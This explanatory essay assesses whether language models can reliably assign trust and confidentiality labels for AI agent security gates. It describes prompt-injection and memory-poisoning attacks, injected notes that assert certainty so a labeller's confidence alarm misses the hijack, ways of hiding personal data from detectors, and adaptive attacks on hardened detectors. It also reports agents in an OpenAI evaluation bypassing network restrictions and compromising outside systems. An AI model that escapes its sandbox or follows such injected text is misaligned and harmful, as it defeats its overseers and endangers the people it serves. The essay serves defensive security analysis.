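Classifiers learn from examples that people or software have already labelled as attacks or harmless. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) at Cisco argue in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* that the labels on harmless examples have to be extremely accurate. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so a usable detector needs a very low false-positive rate, and they consider a higher error rate in the labels unworkable.

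Suppose the target false-positive rate is 0.1%, but 1% of the test texts labelled "harmless" are really attacks. A perfect detector would flag all of those, so its measured rate would be 1%, ten times the target. Its developers could not tell it from a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless text.

In training, the effect of labelling errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. A detector can end up more accurate than its labels if the mistakes are random, because random mistakes have no pattern for it to learn. But if the labelling tool marks most articles about prompt injection as attacks, the detector will learn to do so too. The two language-model judges in Karunanidhi's test wrongly flagged about 4% of the NotInject sentences, and a classifier trained only on their labels would probably repeat many of those errors.

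Swanda and colleagues add that a detector trained on one tool's labels is no better than that tool. Cisco therefore combines labels from several language models, human reviewers, attack signatures and the original datasets. It sends the reviewers the cases most worth checking, such as detections in real customer traffic and texts with borderline scores.

### False statements with no instruction in them

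A stranger can do harm without giving the model an instruction. Karunanidhi tested this on an agent's long-term memory, which stores text from earlier sessions and retrieves it when a later question seems related. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges containing a wrong answer in ordinary language, such as that the user had 15 Spotify playlists when the true number was 20. These 360 entries made up 1.2% of the memory but cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

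The memory system screened every entry with rules and a language model, which together had found 83% of the indirect injections, but it refused none of the 360 entries. Karunanidhi argues that better detectors would not solve this, because telling false statements from true ones generally requires knowledge from outside the text.

Ghadamyari and Habibi had more success with misleading pages. When two thirds of the candidate pages were AI-written clickbait, accuracy fell from 84% to 28%, and filtering all the candidates with Kev-4B brought it back to 83%. But clickbait has a recognisable style, unlike a plain sentence with a wrong number in it.

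Origin labels can help with false statements, at a price. Karunanidhi's memory system marks the user's own messages as "internal", and marks web pages and the output of tools as "untrusted". When it ranks entries for retrieval, it adds a bonus for trust. Leaving out smaller terms, the score is

score = w₁ × similarity + w₂ × trust

Similarity measures how closely an entry matches the question. Trust is 0.7 for internal entries and 0 for untrusted ones. The system originally weighted similarity at w₁ = 0.60 and trust at w₂ = 0.15, so an internal entry gained 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points from trust. An untrusted entry could make up the difference by being 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175 more similar to the question. The false entries reused the wording of the questions, which made them 0.32 more similar than the true ones, and the trust bonus had no measurable effect.

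With w₁ = 0.45 and w₂ = 0.35, an untrusted entry needed a similarity score 0.544 higher to rank above a trusted one. Accuracy under attack rose from 30% to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then removed the false entries and marked the entries with the true answers as untrusted, as if they had come from a web page. The agent answered 85.8% of the questions correctly without the trust bonus and 4.2% with it, because with the bonus the system retrieved no entries that contained an answer.

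The experiment was a deliberate worst case. Karunanidhi estimates that if a tenth of the useful evidence came from untrusted sources, the agent would fail on about a tenth of the questions it could otherwise answer. The labels correctly recorded how each entry had arrived, and the failures came from treating "untrusted" as if it meant "false".

### Labelling each tool once

Labelling tools is a compromise between labelling text by its origin and labelling it by its content. Before an agent starts work, a model labels each tool from its description, and everything the tool later returns gets the same label. The labelling model never sees the e-mails or web pages that a stranger might have written. A person can also check the labels of 80 tools, but could not check a label for every message those tools return.

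Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, use this method in a system called SEAgent. They gave OpenAI's o1 model the descriptions, inputs and outputs of 80 tools from InjecAgent to label, and had people label the same tools independently.

| Label | Possible values | Agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool acts on | local, external, physical | 1.00 |
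| Type of action | read, write, execute | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity of the action | low, moderate, high | 0.77 |
| Privacy of the result | general, personal | 0.87 |
| Integrity of the result | trusted, unfiltered | 0.92 |
| All labels together | | 0.95 |

The overall figure is higher than four of the five separate figures, probably because pooling different kinds of label lowers the agreement expected by chance. The separate figures are more informative. The lowest is for sensitivity, which determines what the gate blocks.

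One of SEAgent's rules blocks write or execute actions of moderate or high sensitivity when unfiltered outside text leads to them. Tools labelled "low" are exempt. The model gave that label to a tool that opens web pages, while people rated it "moderate" because it could take a user to a phishing site. SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids, so it would not catch such a mistake. Ji and colleagues therefore have people review and correct the model's labels. With corrected labels, no attack succeeded on InjecAgent or AgentDojo, whereas 39% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent.

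SEAgent also blocked two legitimate tasks in which an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would remove the false alarms, but almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so a malicious edit could then influence a health record. The original untrusted label seems right, even though it blocks some legitimate tasks.

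Labels on whole tools are coarse. For example, a tool that reads an inbox returns messages from colleagues and strangers under one label. The method also depends on honest tool descriptions, and Ji and colleagues assume that all tools come from a trusted supplier. A stranger who could supply a tool could also write the description that the model reads.

*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed register from ByteDance. It lists each tool's inputs, outputs and side effects, and gives each of these an expected level of confidentiality and integrity. For example, the entry for a command that copies a code repository records that the command creates a local folder, so the folder can get a label even if the tool's reply doesn't mention it. A second register labels individual files, folders and web addresses. On AgentDojo, AgentArmor cut the share of attacks that succeeded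 from 41% to 3% and lowered task completion by only one percentage point. AgentArmor also uses a language model to infer which earlier texts influenced each action, so this result doesn't measure the effect of the labels alone.

Some tools already come with enough information for a cautious label. Under MCP, a tool's developer can note whether it only reads data and whether it interacts with the outside world. Microsoft suggests marking a tool's results as untrusted if it reaches the outside world, and as private if it requires a login. This doesn't require a model, but it depends on the developer's notes.

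### A test on 2,719 functions

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) tested a model on a related task at a larger scale. The paper's tool, Origin, helps investigators find where malicious text entered an agent application. This requires identifying which functions in the application's code deal with external sources, such as users, web pages and language models, and which deal with internal ones, such as the agent's memory.

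These labels don't correspond exactly to "untrusted" and "trusted". The user's request counts as external, and a memory containing a stranger's false statements counts as internal. But assigning them is similar to labelling trust, since the labeller has to establish from the code where data comes from.

The model classified each call inside 2,719 functions from five applications, and ordinary code used those decisions to label each function, leave it unlabelled or mark it "unresolved". The system left 504 functions (18.5%) unresolved. Among the rest, it missed no function that needed a label. It wrongly gave the external label to 4.19% of the functions that didn't need it, and the internal label to 0.78%.

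These rates look excellent, but few functions needed a label at all. Together with the final, human-checked labels, they imply roughly the following numbers.

| | External | Internal |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that needed the label | 194 | 59 |
| Labelled correctly by the model | 112 | 20 |
| Left unresolved | 82 | 39 |
| Given the label wrongly | 88 | 17 |

44% of the external labels the model proposed were wrong, even though the false-positive rate was only 4.19%. The calculation shows no missed labels only because it leaves out unresolved functions, which included nearly half of the functions that needed a label. A gate that treated "unresolved" as "no label needed" would miss all of these. It would be safer to treat unresolved functions as untrusted until somebody has checked them.

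Some of the wrong labels might be useful in a security gate. For example, the model gave the external label to a function that checks online for a newer version of the application. Cai and colleagues count this as an error because the version number isn't information for the user's task. But the reply comes from an outside server, which a cautious gate should take into account.

Cai and colleagues have developers review the model's labels, and tested whether its written explanations help. Four people labelled functions for ten minutes by reading the code themselves, and for another ten minutes by checking the model's reports on different functions. With the reports, they worked 15% to 75% faster, and their accuracy rose by 8 to 50 percentage points, reaching 89% to 100%.

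## How crafted content can change its own label

Most accuracy tests use text whose authors had no stake in how it was labeled. A security label also has to be right when the author has such a stake, because changing the label on a piece of data changes what the gate lets an agent do with it.

### Who wants which label

An outsider, such as someone who sends an e-mail or edits a public web page, wants hostile text to pass as trusted so that it can influence a payment or another consequential action. An insider with access to secret data wants that data to pass as public so that it can leave the organisation. A saboteur wants harmless data marked secret or untrusted so that the gate blocks ordinary work.

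An outsider usually writes only part of what the labeller reads and may never learn which label it assigned. An insider can often edit the whole document. If the company's data loss prevention tool shows a warning, the insider can keep rewording until it disappears. A saboteur may have the easiest job, because one wrongly marked document restricts everything an agent writes after reading it.

Outsiders can attack confidentiality labels too. If a customer's message becomes part of a support ticket and a model labels the whole ticket, the customer's words can influence the label on the staff's notes.

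Disruption is a common aim in practice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected prompt injections, mostly from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Of the 38,675 attacked pages, 43% had injections meant to trigger an unauthorised action, 34% to disrupt the user's task and 18% to extract data. These attacks targeted agents rather than labellers, and the collection leaves out injections that the researchers' filters missed.

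### Text that addresses its labeller

An attacker can avoid a regex's pattern or add decoy data that matches it, but claiming that the document is harmless doesn't change the result.

A language model can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction as well as evidence. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes this problem for investigators who use models to examine digital evidence. A human investigator would check a sentence stating that a file is irrelevant, but a model may follow it as an order to skip the file, and nobody can fully predict whether it will.

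A model told to ignore all of a document's statements about itself would lose useful evidence, because honest authors describe their documents too. For example, a heading that marks a page as a draft for the board is a good reason to label it confidential. A labeller could accept such statements only when they make the label stricter. Insiders and outsiders could then no longer use them to loosen a label, but saboteurs could still use them to make labels too strict.

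Rules, by contrast, fail when an attacker rewords the text or writes it in unusual characters. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports a similar limit for prompt-shield, its author's open-source injection detector. On 8,276 attack texts from three public collections, the detector found about 92% of the attacks that openly told a model to drop its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of the subtler ones, which lacked explicit keywords.

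### Moving news articles to the wrong topic

In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often added text can change a model's label to one the attacker has chosen. The model's task was to sort news articles into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. For each of 200 articles, the researchers randomly picked one of the three wrong topics as the attacker's target, then made 15 versions of the article by adding one of five kinds of text in one of three positions. Some additions gave the model an explicit instruction, and others imitated metadata or a system message.

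The researchers tested five systems. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna is a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted label. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash are general language models, and the other two were smaller models that ran locally. Without an attack, the systems labelled 78% to 90% of the articles correctly. With an attack, 15% to 54% of the inputs moved to the attacker's topic. The attack figures exclude articles that a system had already assigned to that topic by mistake.

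The result doesn't translate directly into an error rate for security labels, because the models labelled articles by topic rather than sensitivity, and no prompt told them to ignore instructions inside the articles. Such a prompt would probably help. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) tested a similar one on models that report the verdict of a logic solver, a program that works out whether a formula can be true. Telling the models that the accompanying notes were untrusted and the solver's verdict was authoritative cut the share of successful attacks from 61% to 14%, but two attacks adapted to the new prompt still succeeded 22% and 43% of the time. A labeller might gain less from such a prompt because it has no verified answer to rely on.

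Sensitivity labels may also be easier to attack than news topic labels. Yao and colleagues ran similar attacks on two other sorting tasks, each with 1,800 attacked texts. On unattacked texts, the systems got at least 96.5% right in the easy task, which had categories such as companies and films, and 71% to 77.5% right in the other, which had overlapping categories such as health and family.

| Attacked texts that moved to the attacker's label | Easy task | Harder task |
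|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 36 | 337 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 52 | 521 |
| gpt-6-luna | 739 | 801 |

The two general models were about ten times as easy to mislead on the task where the right answer was less clear, although the attack texts also differed between the tasks. Difficulty made little difference for gpt-6-luna. Assigning confidentiality tiers and reader lists is closer to the harder task, because even experts disagree on them.

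### Why the model's own confidence doesn't stop this

In one of the study's examples, gpt-6-luna labelled a sports article as sports with a probability of 1.00. After the attack, it labelled the article as world news with a probability of only 0.80. Flagging labels with a low top probability seems a natural defence, and it requires nothing extra because the model already returns the probabilities.

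This signal works well by one common measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked answer is less confident than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Yao and colleagues found values between 0.86 and 0.90 on four of the five systems.

However, an alarm needs a threshold, and it can't go off too often on normal text. Suppose that 92 of 100 normal answers have probabilities near 1.00 and the other eight fall below 0.80. A hijacked answer at 0.80 has a lower probability than 92% of the normal ones, which gives a good ranking score. But an alarm that catches it must also go off on the eight normal answers below 0.80. If the limit is five false alarms per hundred normal answers, the threshold has to be lower, and the alarm misses the hijacked answer.

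The same thing happened in the study. The researchers used 100 separate articles to set each alarm's threshold so that it would go off on at most 5% of normal articles. For the three larger systems, the thresholds were probabilities between 0.62 and 0.70. The researchers then tested a simple note that named the attacker's topic, and the same note with a sentence added asserting that the label was certain.

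| System | Simple note: articles moved | Simple note: moves the alarm missed | Note asserting certainty: articles moved | Note asserting certainty: moves the alarm missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

With the simple note, the alarm missed between 42% and 76% of these moves across four runs, so the figures are rough. The result for the note asserting certainty is much firmer, since the alarm missed at least 92% in every run that used it. The researchers wrote that sentence by hand without trying it on any model. An automated search through 840 combinations of prepared phrases did about as well on these three systems, so an attacker would gain little from being able to query them.

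The alarm fails because the probability comes from the same model that the text has already influenced. Second opinions failed for a related reason, since they also came from models that had read the attacked article. In the cases where the note asserting certainty had worked on one model, another of the three models given the same article also chose the attacker's topic 99% to 100% of the time. Asking the first model again in different words gave the attacker's topic every time.

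Yao and colleagues summarise another experiment that is closer to a security decision, in which open models decided whether to allow or block an agent's actions. Sending a reviewer the 5% of normal traffic about which the models were least confident lowered the average share of attacks that got through only from 60.1% to 56.7%.

### Hiding personal data from a detector

An insider who wants personal data to pass as harmless can change how it is written without giving the labeller any instructions. Ma, Wu and Yan (2026), in *BodhiPromptShield*, tested this on 200 documents from the AI4Privacy collection. They altered personal details that their detectors had found, using eight methods, and counted how many the detectors then missed. Some methods replaced or added characters but left the text readable to a person, and others changed the spelling or capitalisation.

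Invisible characters alone hid 99.7% of the personal details that the rule-based detector had caught before. A small trained classifier did far better, losing under 1% of its detections to six of the eight kinds of alteration. It lost 18.4% when the capitalisation changed and 28.2% when words replaced digits, because it uses the shape of words and the presence of digits to recognise personal data.

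The classifier looks weaker when measured by how much personal data stays readable after masking. It left 8.1% of identifiers readable in unaltered documents, between 8.2% and 13.8% when individual characters were changed, and 19.9% when capitalisation was changed. Alterations that changed the spelling or broke up words left between 45.5% and 72.9% readable. The two tests probably differ because a detector can find part of an altered value and leave the rest readable. A third detector, built on a transformer (the kind of network behind modern language models), left about 90% readable under the two alterations it handled worst, compared with 38% on unaltered text in the main test.

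None of these detectors converted unusual characters to standard ones before reading the text. Ma and colleagues call this the easiest improvement, though they did not test it. The conversion would not help against numbers written as words. It could also conflict with the advice for injection detectors, since Ghadamyari and Habibi's detector recognised attacks better in a page's original code. A system could label both the original and the cleaned text and keep the stricter label, though this would cause more false alarms.

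An insider can also leave out the identifiers and describe the facts. Ma and colleagues asked a person to read 102 texts, most of them masked, and judge whether a reader could still learn a particular sensitive fact. The person said yes for 24% to 53% of the masked texts, depending on the masking method, but these percentages are rough because each method had only 17 texts. In a larger test, a language model had to choose a missing value from four candidates of the same kind. When the small classifier had removed the value from the text, the model still chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A labeller that looks only for names and numbers could mark such texts as free of personal data.

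### Why average accuracy says little about the worst case

Suppose a detector finds every attack of nine kinds but only half of those of a tenth kind. It scores 95% on a test with equal numbers of each kind. An attacker who discovers this weakness will use only the tenth kind, and the score will drop to 50%.

Real detectors are uneven in this way. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. For some kinds of attack, the detectors had high AUROC scores but found less than 20% of the attacks at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. Adjusting a detector to find more attacks of one kind could make it find fewer of another. The format of the text also affects detection. When Chen and colleagues converted web pages from HTML to a simpler text format, detection fell by about 4 percentage points for openly worded attacks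 and by 14 to 16 points for three less direct kinds, although every injection was still on the page.

Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which a test with a fixed set of attacks doesn't capture. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests of most of the defences.

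Known-answer detection, a popular way to detect prompt injections, checks whether a model still follows a test instruction when it also reads the suspect text. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who knows about the test can write text that evades it. In the worst case, the method detected only 1.5% of attacks.

### Detectors built to withstand attack

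Developers have responded by training detectors on harder examples. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on pairs of web pages that were identical except for the injection, so it could not rely on differences in topic or layout. They then used it to screen pages for an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, replacing every flagged page with a notice. For each of 1,024 tasks, an automated attacker started with a real injection and revised it after each failure, making up to 64 attempts.

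| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded on the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, but 60% of attacks succeeded within eight attempts, and nearly all of those also had to make the agent obey. If each attempt had had an independent 5.5% chance of getting past the detector, only about 36% of attacks would have done so even once. The attacker was therefore learning from its failures. It needed an average of 17 attempts per task against the protected agent, compared with 10 against the unprotected one, counting each failed task as 64 attempts. The extra attempts are a real obstacle if each one costs money or risks discovery, but they would do little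 to stop an insider who can keep resubmitting a document.

Fourteen attacks reached their goal even though the detector had blocked the page. Some of them aimed only to disrupt the task, which blocking the page helped them do. The detector also flagged 6.9% of harmless pages, which explains much of the drop in completed tasks.

Other hardened detectors have done better, though against weaker attacks. *AlignSentinel* (2026) describes one that reads a model's attention patterns, which show how strongly each part of a text affects how the model processes the other parts. The detector separates instructions that conflict with the user's task from those that fit it, so it doesn't flag every instruction. On three small open models, it missed none of the original attacks and 5% to 8% of attacks optimised to evade it.

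Evading the detector also made the attacks less effective. Without any detector, the original attacks had redirected the models 41% to 49% of the time, but the optimised ones did so only 17% to 20% of the time. Text that must both fool the detector and steer the model is less effective at each. However, the optimisation ran for only 50 steps per text, and the detector wrongly flagged between 3% and 15% of the harmless texts in this test.

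*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tested another hardened detector on AgentDojo. In one configuration, fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 3% to 8% of the time in the banking and travel tasks, but 30% to 36% in the chat tasks. An organisation that tested only the banking tasks would have greatly underestimated the risk of letting this detector label chat messages as trusted.

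## Is it circular to let a model set the limits on models?

A labelling model reads the same kind of text as the agent it protects, and attackers can steer both. This leads to a general objection to model-written labels:

1. An agent needs a gate because the model that runs it makes mistakes and strangers can steer it.
2. The gate's guarantee holds only if the labels are right.
3. A model that writes the labels also makes mistakes, and strangers can steer it too.
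4. The guarantee therefore rests on the kind of component that the gate was meant to keep in check.

Microsoft similarly explains that a gate can enforce a policy deterministically because it relies on "labels that an attacker can't manipulate" and works independently of the model's judgement. Microsoft's GitHub labels meet that condition, because a stranger who opens an issue in a public repository can't make the repository private. Labels from a model that reads the issue to decide whether to trust it don't meet the condition, because the stranger wrote part of what the model reads.

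The rules of information-flow control lead to the same conclusion. Anything derived from untrusted text is untrusted, including a label that a model computes from a stranger's e-mail. If the model labels the e-mail "trusted" and the gate acts on that label, untrusted data has influenced a decision that it should not influence. Security researchers call a deliberate exception of this kind endorsement, and they call the deliberate release of secret data declassification. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes approving such exceptions securely as a long-standing challenge. A model approves exceptions when it assigns the labels "trusted" and "public", but not when it only makes labels stricter, so the objection applies mainly to labels that loosen a restriction.

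The objection combines three worries. One is a regress, since something has to check the labeller, and something else has to check that. Another is shared failure, where the same text fools both the labeller and the agent. The last is exposure, because a labeller has to read a secret to label it.

### What joins the trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. In an agent system, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, it includes the operating system, the sandbox that confines the agent, the policy and the gate. If the system uses information-flow control, it also includes the labels and the code that carries them along with the data. The agent's model is not part of it, and the guarantee should hold even if that model tries to break it. But the gate can rely on the labels only if it can rely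 on whatever writes them, so a model that writes labels is part of the trusted computing base.

A component that can fail by chance may still be acceptable. Somebody could guess an encryption key on the first try, but cryptographers can calculate the odds and state which problems an attacker would have to solve to do better. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a language model that sets security policy offers no comparable bound, because no precise specification defines what it should allow. A measured error rate of 5% applies to the texts in one test, and an attacker will look for texts outside it.

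An attack on ChatGPT's memory feature shows what can happen when a model writes data that a system later trusts. A document or website contained a hidden instruction, and the ChatGPT app for macOS saved it as a memory, alongside the user's own preferences. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, as part of the address of an invisible image. Saving a stranger's text as a memory had the same effect as labelling it "trusted", even though the feature didn't use explicit labels.

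Kravchenko and colleagues show exactly where a labeller enters a security proof. In their design, the agent's model is outside the trusted computing base, but the components that fill in missing labels, called casts, are inside. One part of the proof shows that no cast can exceed its ceiling, the most permissive label it may assign. Another part shows that the gate will never allow an action that it would have blocked if every piece of data had been labelled from the start. This second part holds only if every cast is sound:

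correct label ⊑ assigned label

A sound label is at least as restrictive as the correct one. Suppose a cast may open a file to all staff at most, and the correct reader list for a salary file contains only the HR department. If the cast labels the file "all staff", it stays within its ceiling, but the label isn't sound, and the gate will release the file to any employee. The proof assumes that labels are sound, and accuracy tests call that assumption into question for language models.

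### Who checks the labeller

A second model could review the first one's labels, but then somebody would have to check the second model. Every security system has to trust some components without having others check them, and these make up its trusted computing base. Many computers, for example, rely on a hardware component to verify the operating system as it loads. The question for language models is therefore whether it is reasonable to trust a labeller in this way.

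One argument for letting a model set the limits is that labelling is a much smaller job than acting as an agent. An agent can combine tools in a huge number of ways, while a labeller picks from a limited set of labels. With two levels of secrecy it has two possible answers, and with reader lists drawn from ten roles it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024. It needs no tools, no memory of earlier documents and no network access. An attacker who hijacks it can make it give a wrong label but can't make it send an e-mail or delete a file, and an agent must then misuse that label before any harm occurs.

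Wang and colleagues, whose survey of 21 agent products found none that let users label data by trust, accept part of this argument. They call using one language model to guard another a circular dependency, but allow that a tightly constrained judge may suit narrow, structured inputs. They don't think it suits open-ended judgements about arbitrary text, and cite research showing that fine-tuned judges become much less accurate on material unlike their training data. A tool description is fairly narrow and structured, but an inbox isn't, even if the labeller has only two possible answers, and a wrong answer can allow something that should have been blocked.

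People can also audit a labeller more easily than an agent. A labeller can label a file store before any request arrives, and a reviewer can check a random sample of the labels before the gate uses them. If the reviewer checks 3,000 documents labelled "public" and finds no mistakes, the error rate among all such labels is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At one document a minute, this check takes 50 hours. In a store with 100,000 documents labelled "public", up to about 100 could still be wrong.

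An audit like this is a sensible place to end the regress for existing documents whose authors had no stake in the label. It provides little evidence about how the labeller will handle a future e-mail from someone who has studied it. The organisation also has to repeat the audit whenever it switches models, since each model in the clinic experiment produced a different access policy.

The reviewer also needs a correct answer to compare with. Somebody can test whether a file contains a working password, but who may read a merger plan is a decision, and the regress ends with the person who has the authority to make it. That person may not judge text better than the model does, but their list of permitted readers is correct because they chose it. A model that predicts their choice therefore still needs their approval or a policy they have written.

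Wang and colleagues argue that better models won't remove the circular dependency, because it comes from the structure of the system. The guarantee will indeed always depend on the labeller, but better models can still reduce the risk. If a new model halves the number of wrong labels on ordinary documents, the gate will make fewer wrongful releases, even though nobody can prove that it will make none.

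### When one text fools both models

For an injected instruction to do damage, the labeller has to mark it as trusted and the agent has to obey it. The chance of both is

P(both fail) = P(labeller fails) × P(agent fails, given that the labeller failed)

Suppose the labeller and the agent each fail on 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 10% of the attacks that fool the labeller also fool the agent, so 1% of all attacks succeed. If the same attacks fool both, 10% succeed and the labeller adds no protection. The table also shows the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

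| Share of the labeller's misses that also fool the agent | Attacks that succeed | At least one success in 8 attempts | At least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 50% | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 100% (fully shared failures) | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |

Independence matters a great deal against an attacker who gets one attempt, but an attacker who gets 64 has an almost even chance of success even if the failures are fully independent. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt will do better than the table's figures.

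There are good reasons to expect the labeller and the agent to fail together. Wang and colleagues point out that a prompt injection that manipulates an agent can potentially manipulate its judge in the same way. This seems most likely when the same base model is used for both, since a phrase that works on the model in one role may well work in the other. Using different models doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently, though. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers developed separate attacks for a model and its guard and used them together to get past both. A single e-mail could likewise include one sentence aimed at the labeller and another aimed at the agent.

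It is harder to say how often models share failures. In the news-article attacks by Yao and colleagues, a note that misled one model also misled another 99% to 100% of the time. This overlap is weak evidence that the failures are related, because the note misled each model on at least 99% of all articles, and independent failures would have overlapped nearly as much.

Chen and colleagues' test of a web-page detector is closer to the case of a labeller and an agent, but it doesn't settle the question either. The detector cut the attacks' first-attempt success rate from 4.0% to 1.4%. It let through 5.5% of the pages with the original injections, so if the detector and the agent had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.2%. But 14 attacks reached their goal even though the detector had blocked the page, and these could account for almost the whole difference.

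Some evidence points the other way, since attack texts optimised to evade the AlignSentinel detector were also worse at redirecting the models. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to try the same attacks on a labeller and an agent built on the same base model and count how many fool both.

Shared failures can also change which labeller is best. Suppose an agent obeys 10% of attacks, and a labelling model built on the same base model misses exactly those. The labeller has a recall of 90%, but the same 10% of attacks still succeed. A fixed rule that misses 60% of attacks, independently of the agent, has a recall of only 40% but would let only 6% succeed. Real rules may be much worse than this, and Karunanidhi's simple ones found none of the indirect attacks. A label based on the data's origin is more likely to be independent of the agent's failures, because no wording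 in a message can change who sent it.

Failures can also coincide without an outside attacker. Agents write files and messages that a labeller may later read, so an agent pursuing a goal can have a reason to influence the label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident during OpenAI's internal evaluations in which agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared service for software packages and bypassed their network restrictions. Without outside direction, they then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had disabled some of the models' safeguards for these evaluations, and no labeller was involved. Still, the incident shows that running two copies of a model separately doesn't make them independent if both can write to the same place.

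### How labelling errors add up

Most wrong labels involve no attack. Suppose a labeller marks 5% of sensitive documents as public, and an agent reads 20 sensitive documents. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label among them is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the errors cluster so strongly that the labeller gets all 20 right or all 20 wrong, the chance is only 5%.

How much harm a wrong label does depends on what else the agent has read. If it reads all 20 documents in one session, the first one with a correct label makes the whole session secret. The chance that the session is still wrongly labeled public is 5% after one document and 0.25% after two. If the agent instead reads one sensitive document in each of 20 separate sessions, no other document can correct a wrong label, and there is a 64% chance that at least one session runs under a public label. So the worst-case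 rule can reduce the effect of misses, although it multiplies the effect of false alarms.

It helps less with reader lists. Suppose the correct list for a salary file is {Alex, Priya}, but a labeller wrongly adds Marco. The agent also reads a project plan with the list {Alex, Marco}. The intersection should be {Alex}, but it is now {Alex, Marco}, so the agent can send Marco the salaries. The project plan's label doesn't prevent this because Marco is allowed to read the plan.

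Integrity labels have a similar weakness. If an agent reads 19 messages from colleagues and one from a stranger, only the stranger's message would make the session untrusted. If the model labels that one message as trusted, the agent can still make payments while it is reading an attacker's text.

Even so, an imperfect labeller can prevent most accidents. Suppose an agent handles one sensitive document in each of 1,000 sessions and, without a gate, would send it to somebody unauthorised in 2% of them, causing 20 leaks. If the labeller misses 5% of the documents, the gate fails to protect 50 sessions, and a 2% leak rate in those gives one leak. This assumes the agent is no more likely to leak the documents the labeller misses than any others. The gain would be smaller if the two models make the same mistakes, which is possible because a text that looks harmless to one may look harmless to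 the other.

### The labeller has to read the secret

By the time a model labels a document as secret, whoever runs the model has already received it. Many organisations use models that other companies run, and a request may pass through several companies on its way to the model.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports how the security company Dragos tested what happens to such requests. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. If anybody used a link or credential, the researchers could tell which prompt it had come from.

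*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three companies that host models, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys, and the attackers tested some of the keys within hours.

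A couple of hundred keys is only about one for every 10,000 prompts that Dragos sent. But losses were concentrated in certain providers and periods, so the risk to a particular document could be higher or lower than that ratio. An organisation labelling its file store through the breached provider at that time could have lost everything it sent.

Privacy settings didn't reliably prevent this. Many providers offer "Zero Data Retention", meaning they don't routinely store prompts and replies after processing them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches had that setting. It also describes a Chinese AI lab whose systems opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests that Dragos had marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention. A private link can itself be a secret if anyone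 who has it can open the page.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, dropped three providers after the study. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it also withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, which are providers' access points for particular models. Some withdrawals were precautionary. The research showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

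MiniMax, an AI developer, said that one of the leaks came from its security monitoring system, which had extracted web links from some requests, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of the affected requests had Zero Data Retention. MiniMax found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or replies had reached third parties, and it has disabled the mechanism where it has confirmed the problem. A labeller also scans data for security reasons, so it too can expose that data.

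An outside provider could also change the label. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Dragos Canary Study* that one seller of model access added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells a tool for catching secrets before they leave a laptop, but the finding is relevant to labelling regardless of who reports it. A company that can add text to a labeller's prompt can influence its answer, and a company that passes the answer back may be able to alter it. Every company that handles the prompt or the answer is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

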